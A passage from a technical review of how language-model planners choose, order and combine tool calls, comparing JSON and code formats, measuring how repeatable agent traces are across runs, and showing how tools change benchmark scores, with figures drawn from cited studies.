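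This requires an extra model call for each choice, and the filter removes some suitable tools. In a test on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools of which two to five were suitable, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable, but it kept only 88.6% of the suitable ones. It did worst when only two were suitable, keeping 77.2% of them. If it keeps only one of the two, no random choice remains, and if it repeatedly leaves out the same one, the filter becomes the source of the bias. The filter also relies on the tools' own descriptions, so a tool whose description exaggerates its abilities could pass.

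More fundamentally, the formula treats an even split as ideal, which makes sense only if the services are equal in everything the user cares about. The services in each *BiasBusters* cluster do the same job, but the paper doesn't establish that they do it equally well. A planner that identified the best service in each cluster and always used it would get the worst possible service bias score, 0.8.

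Suppose five services give correct answers 99%, 95%, 95%, 95% and 70% of the time. Choosing evenly among them gives a correct answer 90.8% of the time, compared with 99% for always using the best. A planner that always uses an arbitrary favourite could get anywhere from 70% to 99%. An even split is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about the services, because it avoids the risk of sending every request to the worst one, but it makes no use of performance records once they exist.

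This objection does little to justify the models' choices in *BiasBusters*. A tool's position in a rotated list has nothing to do with its quality, so favouring a position is a defect even if the services differ in quality. The preferences for particular services also shifted when the researchers changed only the text, which wouldn't have happened if the models had been choosing by performance.

Blankenstein and colleagues also argue that the even split is fair to suppliers, because suppliers of identical services should earn equal amounts. When services differ, treating suppliers equally can conflict with serving users well. For example, someone who needs a correct translation has no reason to send one in five requests to the worst of five translation services so that its supplier earns an equal share.

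*Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* takes differences in quality as its starting point. In this 2026 paper, the planner chooses a kind of tool, such as web search, and a separate program called a router decides which provider will handle the call. The providers accept the same queries and return the same kind of response, but they vary in speed, failures and how much their results contribute to a correct answer. A simple router could give each provider the score

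`r = α × u − (1 − α) × τ`

where `u` is the quality of its results, `τ` is its delay on a common scale, and `α` sets how much quality counts. The paper warns that this formula can reward a fast but poor provider. Take `α` as 0.5. A provider with quality 0.9 and delay 0.6 scores 0.15, while one with quality 0.6 and delay 0.1 scores 0.25 and gets the call. The proposed router instead treats delay as part of the cost of serving a request, so speed alone earns nothing. It learns which provider suits which query from a language model's grades of the results, which avoids the need for known correct answers but makes the router dependent on the grader.

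Faghih and colleagues likewise want planners to choose tools based on past use, either their own or the wider community's. Records of whether past calls succeeded would be much more useful for this than counts of calls. Counts would reinforce the existing bias, because a tool that planners picked for its description would look popular, and planners would then call it even more.

Adding such information to the tool's description may not be enough. When Yang and colleagues labelled tools by reliability, the labels only partly reduced the models' tendency to accept false results in web search. A router can apply the records directly, without depending on how much weight the planner gives to a label. It would still have to send occasional requests to providers that look worse, to find out whether they had improved.

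## Ordering and combining tool calls

After choosing its tools, a planner must decide when to call each one and how to pass results from one call to the next. It can choose one call at a time, write the whole plan before running anything, or write a program that makes the calls. These approaches differ mainly in how much the planner sees while the calls run, which also affects what happens when a step fails.

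In the hotel question from section 1, a planner that works step by step reads the exchange rate in the search results before it writes `3 * 340 * 0.86` for the calculator. A planner that writes its whole plan first doesn't have the rate, so it has to write an expression like `3 * 340 * #E1`, where `#E1` stands for the result of step 1. But a search returns text, not a number, so the plan needs another step to extract the rate, just as a program would need a line of code to do so. If the search returns last year's rate, only the step-by-step planner has a chance to detect this before the multiplication.

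| Approach | What the planner reads | What it writes | What happens when a step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | The question and every result so far | The next call, or a few independent calls | The error enters the context, and the planner can try something else |
| Plan first | The question and the tool descriptions | All the calls, with placeholders for results | Later steps run on the bad result unless the scaffold stops them |
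| Program | The question and the tool descriptions | Code that makes the calls and processes their results | The code deals with the error if the planner foresaw it; otherwise it crashes or carries on with a wrong value |

### One call at a time

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation (the action's result). A thought only adds text to the context, such as "I need to search x, find y, then find z", which the model can use when it picks the next action. The team tested this with Google's PaLM-540B and a deliberately basic Wikipedia tool, which could fetch the first five sentences of a page or find the next sentence containing a given phrase.

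Combining ReAct with chain of thought, in which the model reasons from memory, worked better than using either alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia pages, ReAct scored 27.4% and chain of thought scored 29.4%. The best score, 35.1%, came from starting with ReAct and, if it had no answer after seven steps, taking the most common answer from 21 attempts without tools. On FEVER, a set of claims to check, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain of thought scored 56.3%. The best score, 64.6%, came from starting with multiple attempts without tools and switching to ReAct when fewer than half of them agreed.

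A model that sees a bad result may still respond to it poorly. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA and traced 47% to faulty reasoning, including cases where the model repeated the same thoughts and actions in a loop. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering. None of the failures came from invented facts, which caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought.

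*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct succeeds because it alternates thoughts and actions. It attributes ReAct's performance in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, mainly to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupted the model. This criticism of the written thoughts and examples doesn't undermine the case for reading one result before choosing the next call, which current models do without worked examples.

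### The whole plan at once

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as a planner that writes a list of tasks and marks which results each task needs. The tools came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Suppose a user supplies a photo of a person and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose. Task 0 detects the pose. Task 1 draws the picture, and its entry contains `"dep": [0]`, meaning it depends on task 0, and a placeholder for the pose file. The scaffold fills in the placeholder when task 0 finishes. It can run independent tasks at the same time. Chameleon's plan, by comparison, was just a list of tool names.

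The planner names only the type of each task. The scaffold then shortlists the most downloaded models of that type, and another model call picks one to carry out the task.

Each stage can introduce an error that affects later stages. In a test on 130 requests with GPT-3.5, human reviewers judged 78% of the plans and 84% of the model choices rational, but the system resolved only 63% of the requests. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a feasible plan, and that output in the wrong format can interrupt the workflow.

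*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that plans its tool calls in advance, mainly to save money. A planner lists each step's tool, input and a label, such as `#E1`, for the result. Later inputs can include earlier labels, which the scaffold replaces with real results as it runs the tools. A final model call, the solver, reads the plan and all the results and writes the answer.

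The saving comes from reading less text. A step-by-step planner has to process the instructions, the examples and all previous steps again at every call. If the fixed text is `F` tokens long, each step adds `s` tokens and there are `k` steps, the total input is roughly

`k × F + s × k(k − 1) / 2`

A system like ReWOO reads the fixed text about twice, once to plan and once to answer, and each step once:

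`2 × F + k × s`

With 1,000 tokens of fixed text and 300 tokens per step, the totals are 8,000 and 3,500 tokens for five steps, and 23,500 and 5,000 for ten. Discounts for recently processed text now reduce the difference in cost.

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public benchmarks, using GPT-3.5 for both. ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens on average. The largest saving was on HotpotQA, where ReAct averaged 9,795 tokens and ReWOO averaged 1,986. The team also reports an absolute accuracy gain of 4.4 points, but its scores on the six benchmarks average to a gain of 2.6 points.

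Surprisingly, ReWOO did better even though it plans its tool calls before seeing any results. To find out why, the team examined 100 wrong answers from each system on HotpotQA, some of which had more than one cause. Bad reasoning contributed to 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct often tried one tool, switched to another when that failed, and then went back to the first, until it ran out of context. That happened in 18 of its failures and none of ReWOO's. The limit was 4,096 tokens, far less than current models can hold, so this part of ReWOO's advantage has largely disappeared.

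ReWOO had more failures in which the tool returned nothing useful (29, compared with 20) or the solver missed an answer that was in the results (11, compared with 3). In one kind of failure, the plan was to search Wikipedia for a person and then have a language model extract their age, but the search results didn't contain their age.

These results seem to conflict with the ToolQA tests in section 2, where ReAct did far better than Chameleon. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Many HotpotQA questions require predictable steps, such as looking up two things and comparing them, which a planner can write in advance. ToolQA requires exact database arguments, which are easier to get right after seeing what the database returns. ReWOO's planner also writes the inputs for its tools, unlike Chameleon's.

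Xu and colleagues then made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. They describe ReWOO as relatively robust, but with broken tools both systems did much worse than GPT-3.5 did when asked the questions directly without tools (37.8%). ReWOO's behaviour isn't obviously better than ReAct's, either, because someone who asked for a search might rather be told that it failed than get an answer from memory.

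Planning ahead also works poorly when the planner has no information about its surroundings. In an AlfWorld example from Xu and colleagues, the task is to put a vase in a safe, in a room with a dozen shelves and several drawers and cabinets. A planner that can't start by observing the room has to write steps for every place the vase might be, while one that works step by step can stop searching when it finds the vase.

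### Writing a program

A program can repeat a call for every item in a list or choose between calls depending on a result, neither of which is possible in a plain list of steps. The early systems of this kind answered questions about images. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, introduced VisProg, in which GPT-3 writes a short program without seeing the image. Each line runs one of 20 modules and gives the result a name, as in this line from a program that turns a red car blue:

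`OBJ1=Select(image=IMAGE, object=OBJ0, query='red car')`

An interpreter runs the lines of a VisProg program in order and stores each result under its name. It also produces a visual summary of every step, so a person can see where the program went wrong. The program closely resembles a ReWOO plan, which also has fixed steps and named results.

One of Gupta and Kembhavi's examples shows how such a program can fail without raising an error. The program is meant to determine whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people wearing helmets. It finds the people, crops the image to the area on their left and checks that area for a small truck. It returns "left" if it finds one and "right" otherwise. It therefore also returns "right" when the vision model fails to detect a truck on the left, or when the picture contains no truck.

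*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) used OpenAI's Codex to write ordinary Python that called vision models for tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth. Codex could therefore use all of Python's built-in functions, and its programs needed no special interpreter. The model needed no further training, but according to *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024), ViperGPT's performance depends heavily on examples that people wrote for each dataset.

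A model can combine writing programs with step-by-step planning. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, which runs each program the model writes and adds the output or error message to the model's context. The model can then correct its code or write the next program.

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks, most of which needed several calls to several tools. The best model, a GPT-4 preview from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks when it wrote its tool calls as code, 53.7% when it wrote them in plain text and 52.4% when it wrote them as JSON, a structured data format. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with code. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models, but this count includes several open models that solved hardly any tasks in any format. Claude Instant solved more tasks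 with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%).

Error messages help less when the program changed something before it failed. If a script crashes after sending six of ten emails, running the corrected script from the start sends those six again. Retrying a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through carries the same risk.

### The travel-budget example

Anthropic illustrates programmatic tool calling with the task of finding which team members exceeded their travel budgets for the third quarter. The planner has three tools, which list the members of a department, return a person's expenses for a quarter, and give the budget for each level of seniority.

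With JSON calls, the planner gets a list of 20 people and requests each person's expenses. Each result contains 50 to 100 lines for items such as flights, hotels and meals. Anthropic puts the total at over 2,000 lines, all of which enter the context. The planner then has to add up each person's spending by reading the figures, and compare each total with the right budget.

With programmatic calling, the planner writes one script that gets the list of people, looks up the budget once for each level of seniority, and requests everyone's expenses at the same time. The script then adds up each person's expenses, compares the total with their limit, and prints the name, total and limit of anyone who overspent. Only those two or three entries enter the planner's context. The arithmetic is exact, and the planner doesn't have to run again between calls.

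The calls still pass through the developer's application. When the script calls a tool, it pauses while Anthropic's system sends the application a request marked as coming from the script. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the script. The application can therefore check or refuse each call, even though the planner never reads the results. Section 10 discusses how to log these calls.

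Anthropic tested other tasks. On complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The large token saving follows directly from the design, but the accuracy gains are modest and were reported by the company that sells the feature.

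The example also shows how a planner can miss a mistake. Anthropic's script adds up every expense the tool returns and compares the total with the travel limit, so if the tool also returned a laptop or a software licence, the script would count it as travel. A planner that read each expense might notice the laptop, but one that saw only names, totals and limits would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Anthropic therefore advises against programmatic calling when the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

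### JSON calls compared with code

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on newer models. The study tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The models wrote JSON calls in one condition and a Python script that called the same tools as functions in the other. A task counted as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments.

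Code matched or beat JSON in 11 of the 14 models. The largest gains were for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, at 10.6 points each. But code did slightly worse on average across all 14 models, because the losses in the other three outweighed the gains.

| Accuracy (%) | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 models | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| The 11 models that did at least as well with code | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |
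| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |

These three models often wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a line break, and Python rejected the script. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had this problem while the older GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano did not, although Patel and colleagues present it as a weakness of older models. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did well with code in some of the team's other tests, so the failure may depend partly on how the scaffold prompts the model for the script.

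The test allowed each model only one script and scored any crash as zero. In a system like CodeAct, the model would have seen the error message and could have tried again. The three low scores therefore reflect how often these models wrote a broken script on the first try, and probably overstate how often they would fail in practice.

Code also did worse than JSON on tasks that required several independent calls, with average accuracy of 71.4% against 85.5% in the two main parallel categories. Patel and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the line-break failures, since these tasks need longer scripts, and report that the gap narrows when the three affected models are excluded.

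Code had an advantage over JSON for very large batches of calls. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call when a task needed up to 70. Its accuracy dropped to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100, because it left some out. With code, it was right every time at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 JSON calls, so this isn't a limit of JSON calling in general. Code used more tokens than JSON for small batches and fewer above about 26 calls.

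Code's advantage also grew with the length of the chain when each call depended on the one before. For chains of 12 or more calls, code was 18.8 points more accurate. But few of the 52 chain tasks were that long, and across all 52, code did better in six models, worse in seven and equally well in one. In most models, code took roughly half as long.

A more basic problem is that the simulated tools only returned the arguments they had received, not real results. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7 and use it as the side of a square. The circumference tool returned only the radius, so the model's script calculated 43.98 itself and passed that to the next tool. With real tools, a script should pass on what the first tool returned, but here that would have produced the wrong argument. The chain results therefore measure whether a model can work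 out the intermediate values from its own knowledge and write the calls correctly. They are weak evidence of how models handle tasks like the hotel question, where the model can't know the exchange rate until a tool returns it.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares code with structured calls using tools that do return results. The Apple benchmark has 511 tools in 16 simulated areas such as email, shopping and notes, and a call can change the data that later calls find. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate was 7.7 percentage points higher with code than with structured calls, and Qwen 3.5-397B's was 6.6 points higher. For GPT-5.4 the difference was only 1.2 points, and Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. Models in the structured condition could also run code through one of the tools, which may have narrowed the gap. Ma and colleagues conclude that neither format is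 better overall, so a developer needs to test both with the model they plan to use.

### From captioners to models that see

Images used to require extra steps in the plan because the planner could read only text. In one example from HuggingGPT's prompt, a user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing. The plan sends the picture to four vision models, which caption it, classify it, detect the objects in it and answer a question about it. As in Chameleon, the language model could not recover anything these tools left out.

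Current models take the image itself as input, so a question like this needs no tools. Unlike a captioner, which returns text, image tools now mostly return an edited image for the model to look at again, for example one that has been cropped to a small label, turned the right way up or given more contrast.

MM-ToolSandBox tests whether models can act on images. In its 258 scenarios, a simulated user sends three to six images over several turns and asks for something that depends on them, such as filling a shopping cart with the right quantities of the products shown. The models receive the images directly and can choose whether to crop, rotate or enhance them.

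The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 48.8% of the scenarios. In 53% of its failures, it followed the right steps but took wrong information from an image, most often by misidentifying an object or misreading small text. In another 23%, it failed to carry out the main task. For the smallest model, Qwen 3.5-4B, 51% of failures were in planning and carrying out the task. Among the models tested, reading images became the main difficulty as planning improved. More capable models released since then may score higher.

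Cropping or enhancing the images would not necessarily have fixed these mistakes. The instructions for the main test may even have discouraged the models from trying, by prohibiting the use of tools to fetch an image again once the user had attached it and by requiring a best effort when text was hard to read. Scenarios in which all the images arrived at the start were nearly 20 points harder than those in which the images arrived gradually. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the need to refer back to pictures from dozens of tool calls earlier, which is when a second look might help most.

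Mistakes in reading an image have also become harder to trace. Chameleon kept its captioner's description of a kite in the cache as text, so anyone could compare it with the picture. If a model reads the picture itself, a mistake may not be visible until the model passes a wrong argument in a later call.

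## Whether the same planner makes the same choices twice

A planner can produce different traces for the same request. This makes a failure that appears in one run out of five hard to reproduce, and it makes one successful test weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

### Why the traces differ

When a planner makes different choices from the same prompt, the main cause is random sampling. At a temperature of 1, the software running the model picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. If a model gives one tool a probability of 70% and another 30%, two runs at temperature 1 will choose the same tool 58% of the time.

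The longer the trace, the more likely two runs are to diverge. If two runs that have matched so far have a 90% chance of making the same next call, they will match for three calls 73% of the time, but for 30 calls only 4% of the time.

Vague requests make a planner's choices vary more between runs because they spread the probability over several reasonable tool calls. A planner asked to "help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" could start with the calendar, the inbox or the contact list.

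Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make every run identical. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model produces.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary between runs, using 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems. Overall scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. With one scaffold, it solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another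 model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both settings.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a Python web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which it planned to "search for the Paginator class" in one run and to "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The small difference in wording changed the outcome because each tool result entered the context and influenced the next call.

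### Two measures of repeatability

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied repeatability in ordinary office tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar or calculating the value of a shop's stock. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each did 19 tasks ten times, producing 1,140 traces. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so they could not cause differences between runs.

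Tool sequence similarity compares the names of the tools in two traces, in order:

`1 − (edits / number of calls in the longer trace)`

An edit adds, removes or replaces one call. Argument consistency compares the inputs instead. It lines up the two traces by position and, at each position that both reach, calculates

`arguments in both calls / distinct arguments in either call`

An argument counts as shared by two runs only if it has the same name and exactly the same value in each. Yagubyan averages each measure over every pair of runs.

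Suppose a user twice asks the same planner to find an email about the budget and send Alice the total. In one run, the planner reads the email before writing to Alice, and in the other, it takes the total from the search results.

| Position | Run A | Run B | Arguments in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: query = "budget" | Search: query = "budget" | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Read: message = 12 | Email: to = Alice, body = "$500" | 0 of 3 |
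| 3 | Email: to = Alice, body = "$500" | – | Not compared |

Removing the read call turns run A into run B. That is one edit, and the longer trace has three calls, so the sequence similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Both runs searched for the same word and sent the same email, but run B sent the email one step earlier, so argument consistency is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5.

If run B had made all three calls but searched for "Q1 budget", its sequence similarity with run A would be 1. Its argument consistency would be 0.67, because that measure counts "budget" and "Q1 budget" as completely different.

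Across all models and tasks, sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that models reliably choose the same tools in the same order but vary the arguments. As the example shows, argument consistency can be lower than sequence similarity even when no tool receives different arguments, so the gap probably overstates how much the arguments varied. Models did word their search queries and messages differently from run to run, so some of the variation was real.

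Both measures were lower on the four deliberately ambiguous tasks. Sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89 on the others, and argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72. Yagubyan advises developers to clarify requests before they consider switching models. For tool sequences, however, the choice of model mattered at least as much as ambiguity. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71 on sequence similarity, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

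### Whether unstable plans fail more often

Yagubyan also checked whether each run had completed its task, and 77.1% had. When a model's tool sequences for a task were stable, with a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences were unstable. The paper's text describes this as a split at the median, but a chart shows almost the same percentages for the top and bottom thirds, so the difference between the two halves may be smaller.

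Argument consistency was not significantly correlated with correctness (0.12, compared with 0.32 for sequence similarity). The reported significance levels imply about 75 combinations of model and task, but the study had 114, so the analysis may have left some out.

Yagubyan's scoring makes the contrast less convincing. A run counted as correct only if it used every required tool, so leaving one out in some runs lowered both sequence similarity and correctness. The checks on arguments were much looser and could miss harmful differences. In a task to tell Alice that a meeting had moved to 3pm, the check looked only for "3pm" in the message, so it would have accepted an email saying that the meeting had moved *from* 3pm.

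Yagubyan also states that a run that departs from a reference trace is nearly three times as likely to fail. The 90.2% and 61.2% figures can't establish this, because they compare tasks that have stable sequences with tasks that have unstable ones, not typical runs with unusual runs of the same task. An unusual run may also be the correct one if the other nine runs out of ten make the same mistake.

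Difficult tasks could also make a planner less repeatable and less accurate. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested for this with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, using one tool to search for documents, another to read them and a third to submit the answer. The models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of tool calls per question. They were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used one or two sequences, and 41% to 65% on questions where they used four or more.

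Much of that gap came from differences in question difficulty. Among questions the models usually got right, it shrank from 45 points to 17 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 33 to 7 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty across all questions, the relationship between repeatability and accuracy remained significant for three of the four models. Unstable sequences are therefore associated with errors for some models, but less strongly than the raw percentages suggest.

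*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Yagubyan's two measures on newer models and longer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B did each task ten times, and average trace lengths ranged from 10 to 33 steps. Each measure's score was how often it ranked a task that a model usually completed above one that it usually failed, so 0.5 is chance level. Argument consistency did better, averaging 0.729 against 0.674 for sequence similarity, which reverses Yagubyan's result.

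The tools probably explain part of the difference. In AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, "go to" accounts for 41% to 60% of steps, and only its argument shows where the planner went. In AppWorld, the models used between 173 and 227 different functions, and the function names show much more of what the planner is doing. Sequence similarity scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on AppWorld, about as well as argument consistency. It scored close to chance on WebShop, a shopping test in which the planner searches, clicks, selects and buys in almost every run.

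Ma, Zhang and colleagues also propose a measure that compares the choices of different runs only when they face the same situation with the same information, rather than comparing calls by position. In one AlfWorld task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 made the same choice, so agreement at that point was 0.44. All ten runs later reached the same place, made identical choices from there and succeeded. The measure averaged 0.811 across the three tests but still did poorly on WebShop.

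### Looking only at the first calls

Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between traces came in the first two steps, and suggests that checking the first two calls is enough to detect most inconsistent runs. But these traces were short, averaging 1.9 calls for easy tasks and 3.0 for hard ones. If the first difference between two three-call traces were equally likely to come at any step, it would come in the first two steps 67% of the time. The 60% figure is therefore poor evidence that planners are especially unstable at the start, and a poor guide to where traces with 30 calls first differ.

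Early differences also predict failure poorly. In Mehta's search tasks, agreement at the second step scored between 0.49 and 0.60 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) found that agreement on the first action usually predicted failure at close to chance level on τ²-bench, a test of customer service. The first action was usually a message to the customer, so it revealed little about which tools the planner would use later. Comparing the set of tools used in the whole trace often worked better, but no measure was best for every model and dataset.

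### Making the same mistake every time

A planner can also be consistently wrong. Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave coding agents 50 software problems and ran each agent five times per problem. On 19 of them, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs, and all five fixes failed. Its wrong fixes for the same problem were much more alike than fixes for different problems, which suggests it misunderstood the problem in the same way each time.

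The traces were much less alike. The similarity of GPT-5's command sequences averaged 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all 50 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.13, yet it solved 27 of the problems in all five runs. A low similarity score may therefore mean only that there were many ways to inspect the code.

Repeated mistakes limit what a developer can gain by running a planner several times. In the HotpotQA tests, taking the most common answer from three runs improved accuracy by no more than 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed helped GPT-5, Claude and Llama 3.1 70B more, raising their accuracy to 87–88%, but they then answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy hardly improved, at 73.4%.

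Mistakes can be harder to detect in a more repeatable planner. On HotpotQA, Claude used the fewest different sequences of actions across repeated runs, and Llama used the most. Claude followed at most two sequences on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama, so checking for disagreement between runs would catch fewer of Claude's errors.

### Temperature and newer models

Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0 throughout, so the same models may be more repeatable at lower temperatures. Mehta ran a small test at temperature 0, with five runs of each of 20 search questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the same sequence in every run of a question, while Llama averaged 2.3 different sequences per question. Temperature 0 may have made runs more consistent here than it did for the coding agents because short tasks with three tools offer few chances to diverge.

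Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. If `p` is the share of runs that succeeded, the consistency of the outcome is

`(2p − 1)²`

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The average score across tasks was low for every model, and the newest models didn't reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Models tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order, so Yagubyan's finding of stable sequences may not extend to longer tasks.

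Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Temperature may also have contributed, because the reasoning models didn't allow a temperature of 0 and ran at their default settings.

An average score can hide this variation, because a model can solve different tasks on each run and still get a similar total. When Ma and colleagues repeated the whole MM-ToolSandBox test three times, the success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. With one scaffold in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of problems per run, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the problems at least once but only 15.5% every time.

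Variation between runs can be useful when a developer can test each attempt and keep one that works, as with software fixes. It is much less useful when an attempt sends an email or issues a refund.

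## What tools add to a model's measured abilities

A test score needs careful interpretation because it can vary by chance between runs. It also depends on which tools the model had, how the scaffold presented them, how long the model could work and who marked the answers.

### One model, several scores

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable's stricter safeguards probably explain much of the gap, but some of it could be chance, since each score has a standard error of up to 2 points.

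The form of the input matters too. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Databricks, which created the test, supplied them as images to Fable 5, another version of the same model, and it scored 57.9%.

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this run cost $19,000 and used a scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The score therefore applies to Astra with that scaffold, and a developer who uses a simpler one may not match it.

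Crashed runs can change a benchmark score. On Toolathlon, which tests tool use across 32 applications, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% in Anthropic's own tests and 76.2% on the public leaderboard. Anthropic attributes the difference to 11 of the leaderboard's 324 runs, which were scored as failures after the test software recorded no activity.

### What each kind of tool adds

A search tool supplies facts that the model didn't learn in training. A code interpreter does exact arithmetic and can process more data than a model can reliably track in its context. Action tools let the model change something, such as a customer record. The Chameleon paper estimates these contributions by disabling one tool at a time. Developers now often publish a model's scores with and without a whole set of tools.

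Anthropic gives several such pairs for Fable 5.1, with one for Mythos 5.1 on the maths test:

| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Read values from specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Write code that reproduces a machine part from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| ArXivMath | Solve research-level maths problems | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about long documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

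The BenchCAD score is the volume the model's part shares with the original, divided by the total volume the two cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1.

Tools raise scores on Chartography and BenchCAD mostly by letting the model analyse images and check its work, rather than by supplying missing facts. The model gets the same chart or pictures with or without tools. With tools, it can also crop the image and analyse it with code. On BenchCAD, it can also inspect the shape its program produces and correct the program, whereas without tools it has to write the program without seeing the result.

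ArXivMath left little room for improvement, and tools added five correct answers in 196 attempts. On GDP.pdf, tools made no real difference to Fable 5.1's score, though they raised the older Fable 5's from 82.7% to 87.1%.

Tools can also narrow or reverse one model's lead over another. On Chartography, Fable 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 by 13 points without tools but by only 3.2 points with them. On BenchCAD, Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 without tools (0.376 against 0.366) but much lower with them (0.675 against 0.821), so someone using the scores without tools to choose a model for design work with tools would have picked the weaker one.

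Comparing scores with and without tools makes little sense for action tools. AutomationBench puts a model in a simulated company with 47 applications and checks whether the right records have changed. Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of the tasks. Without tools, it would score zero even if it described every update correctly, so the difference between the two conditions would simply equal its score with tools.

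### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known paired results come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. One question asks for the name of Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the organisers received more than 70,000 submissions and automatically rejected any question that the models of the time could answer. When the exam launched in January 2025, the best model scored 8.3%.

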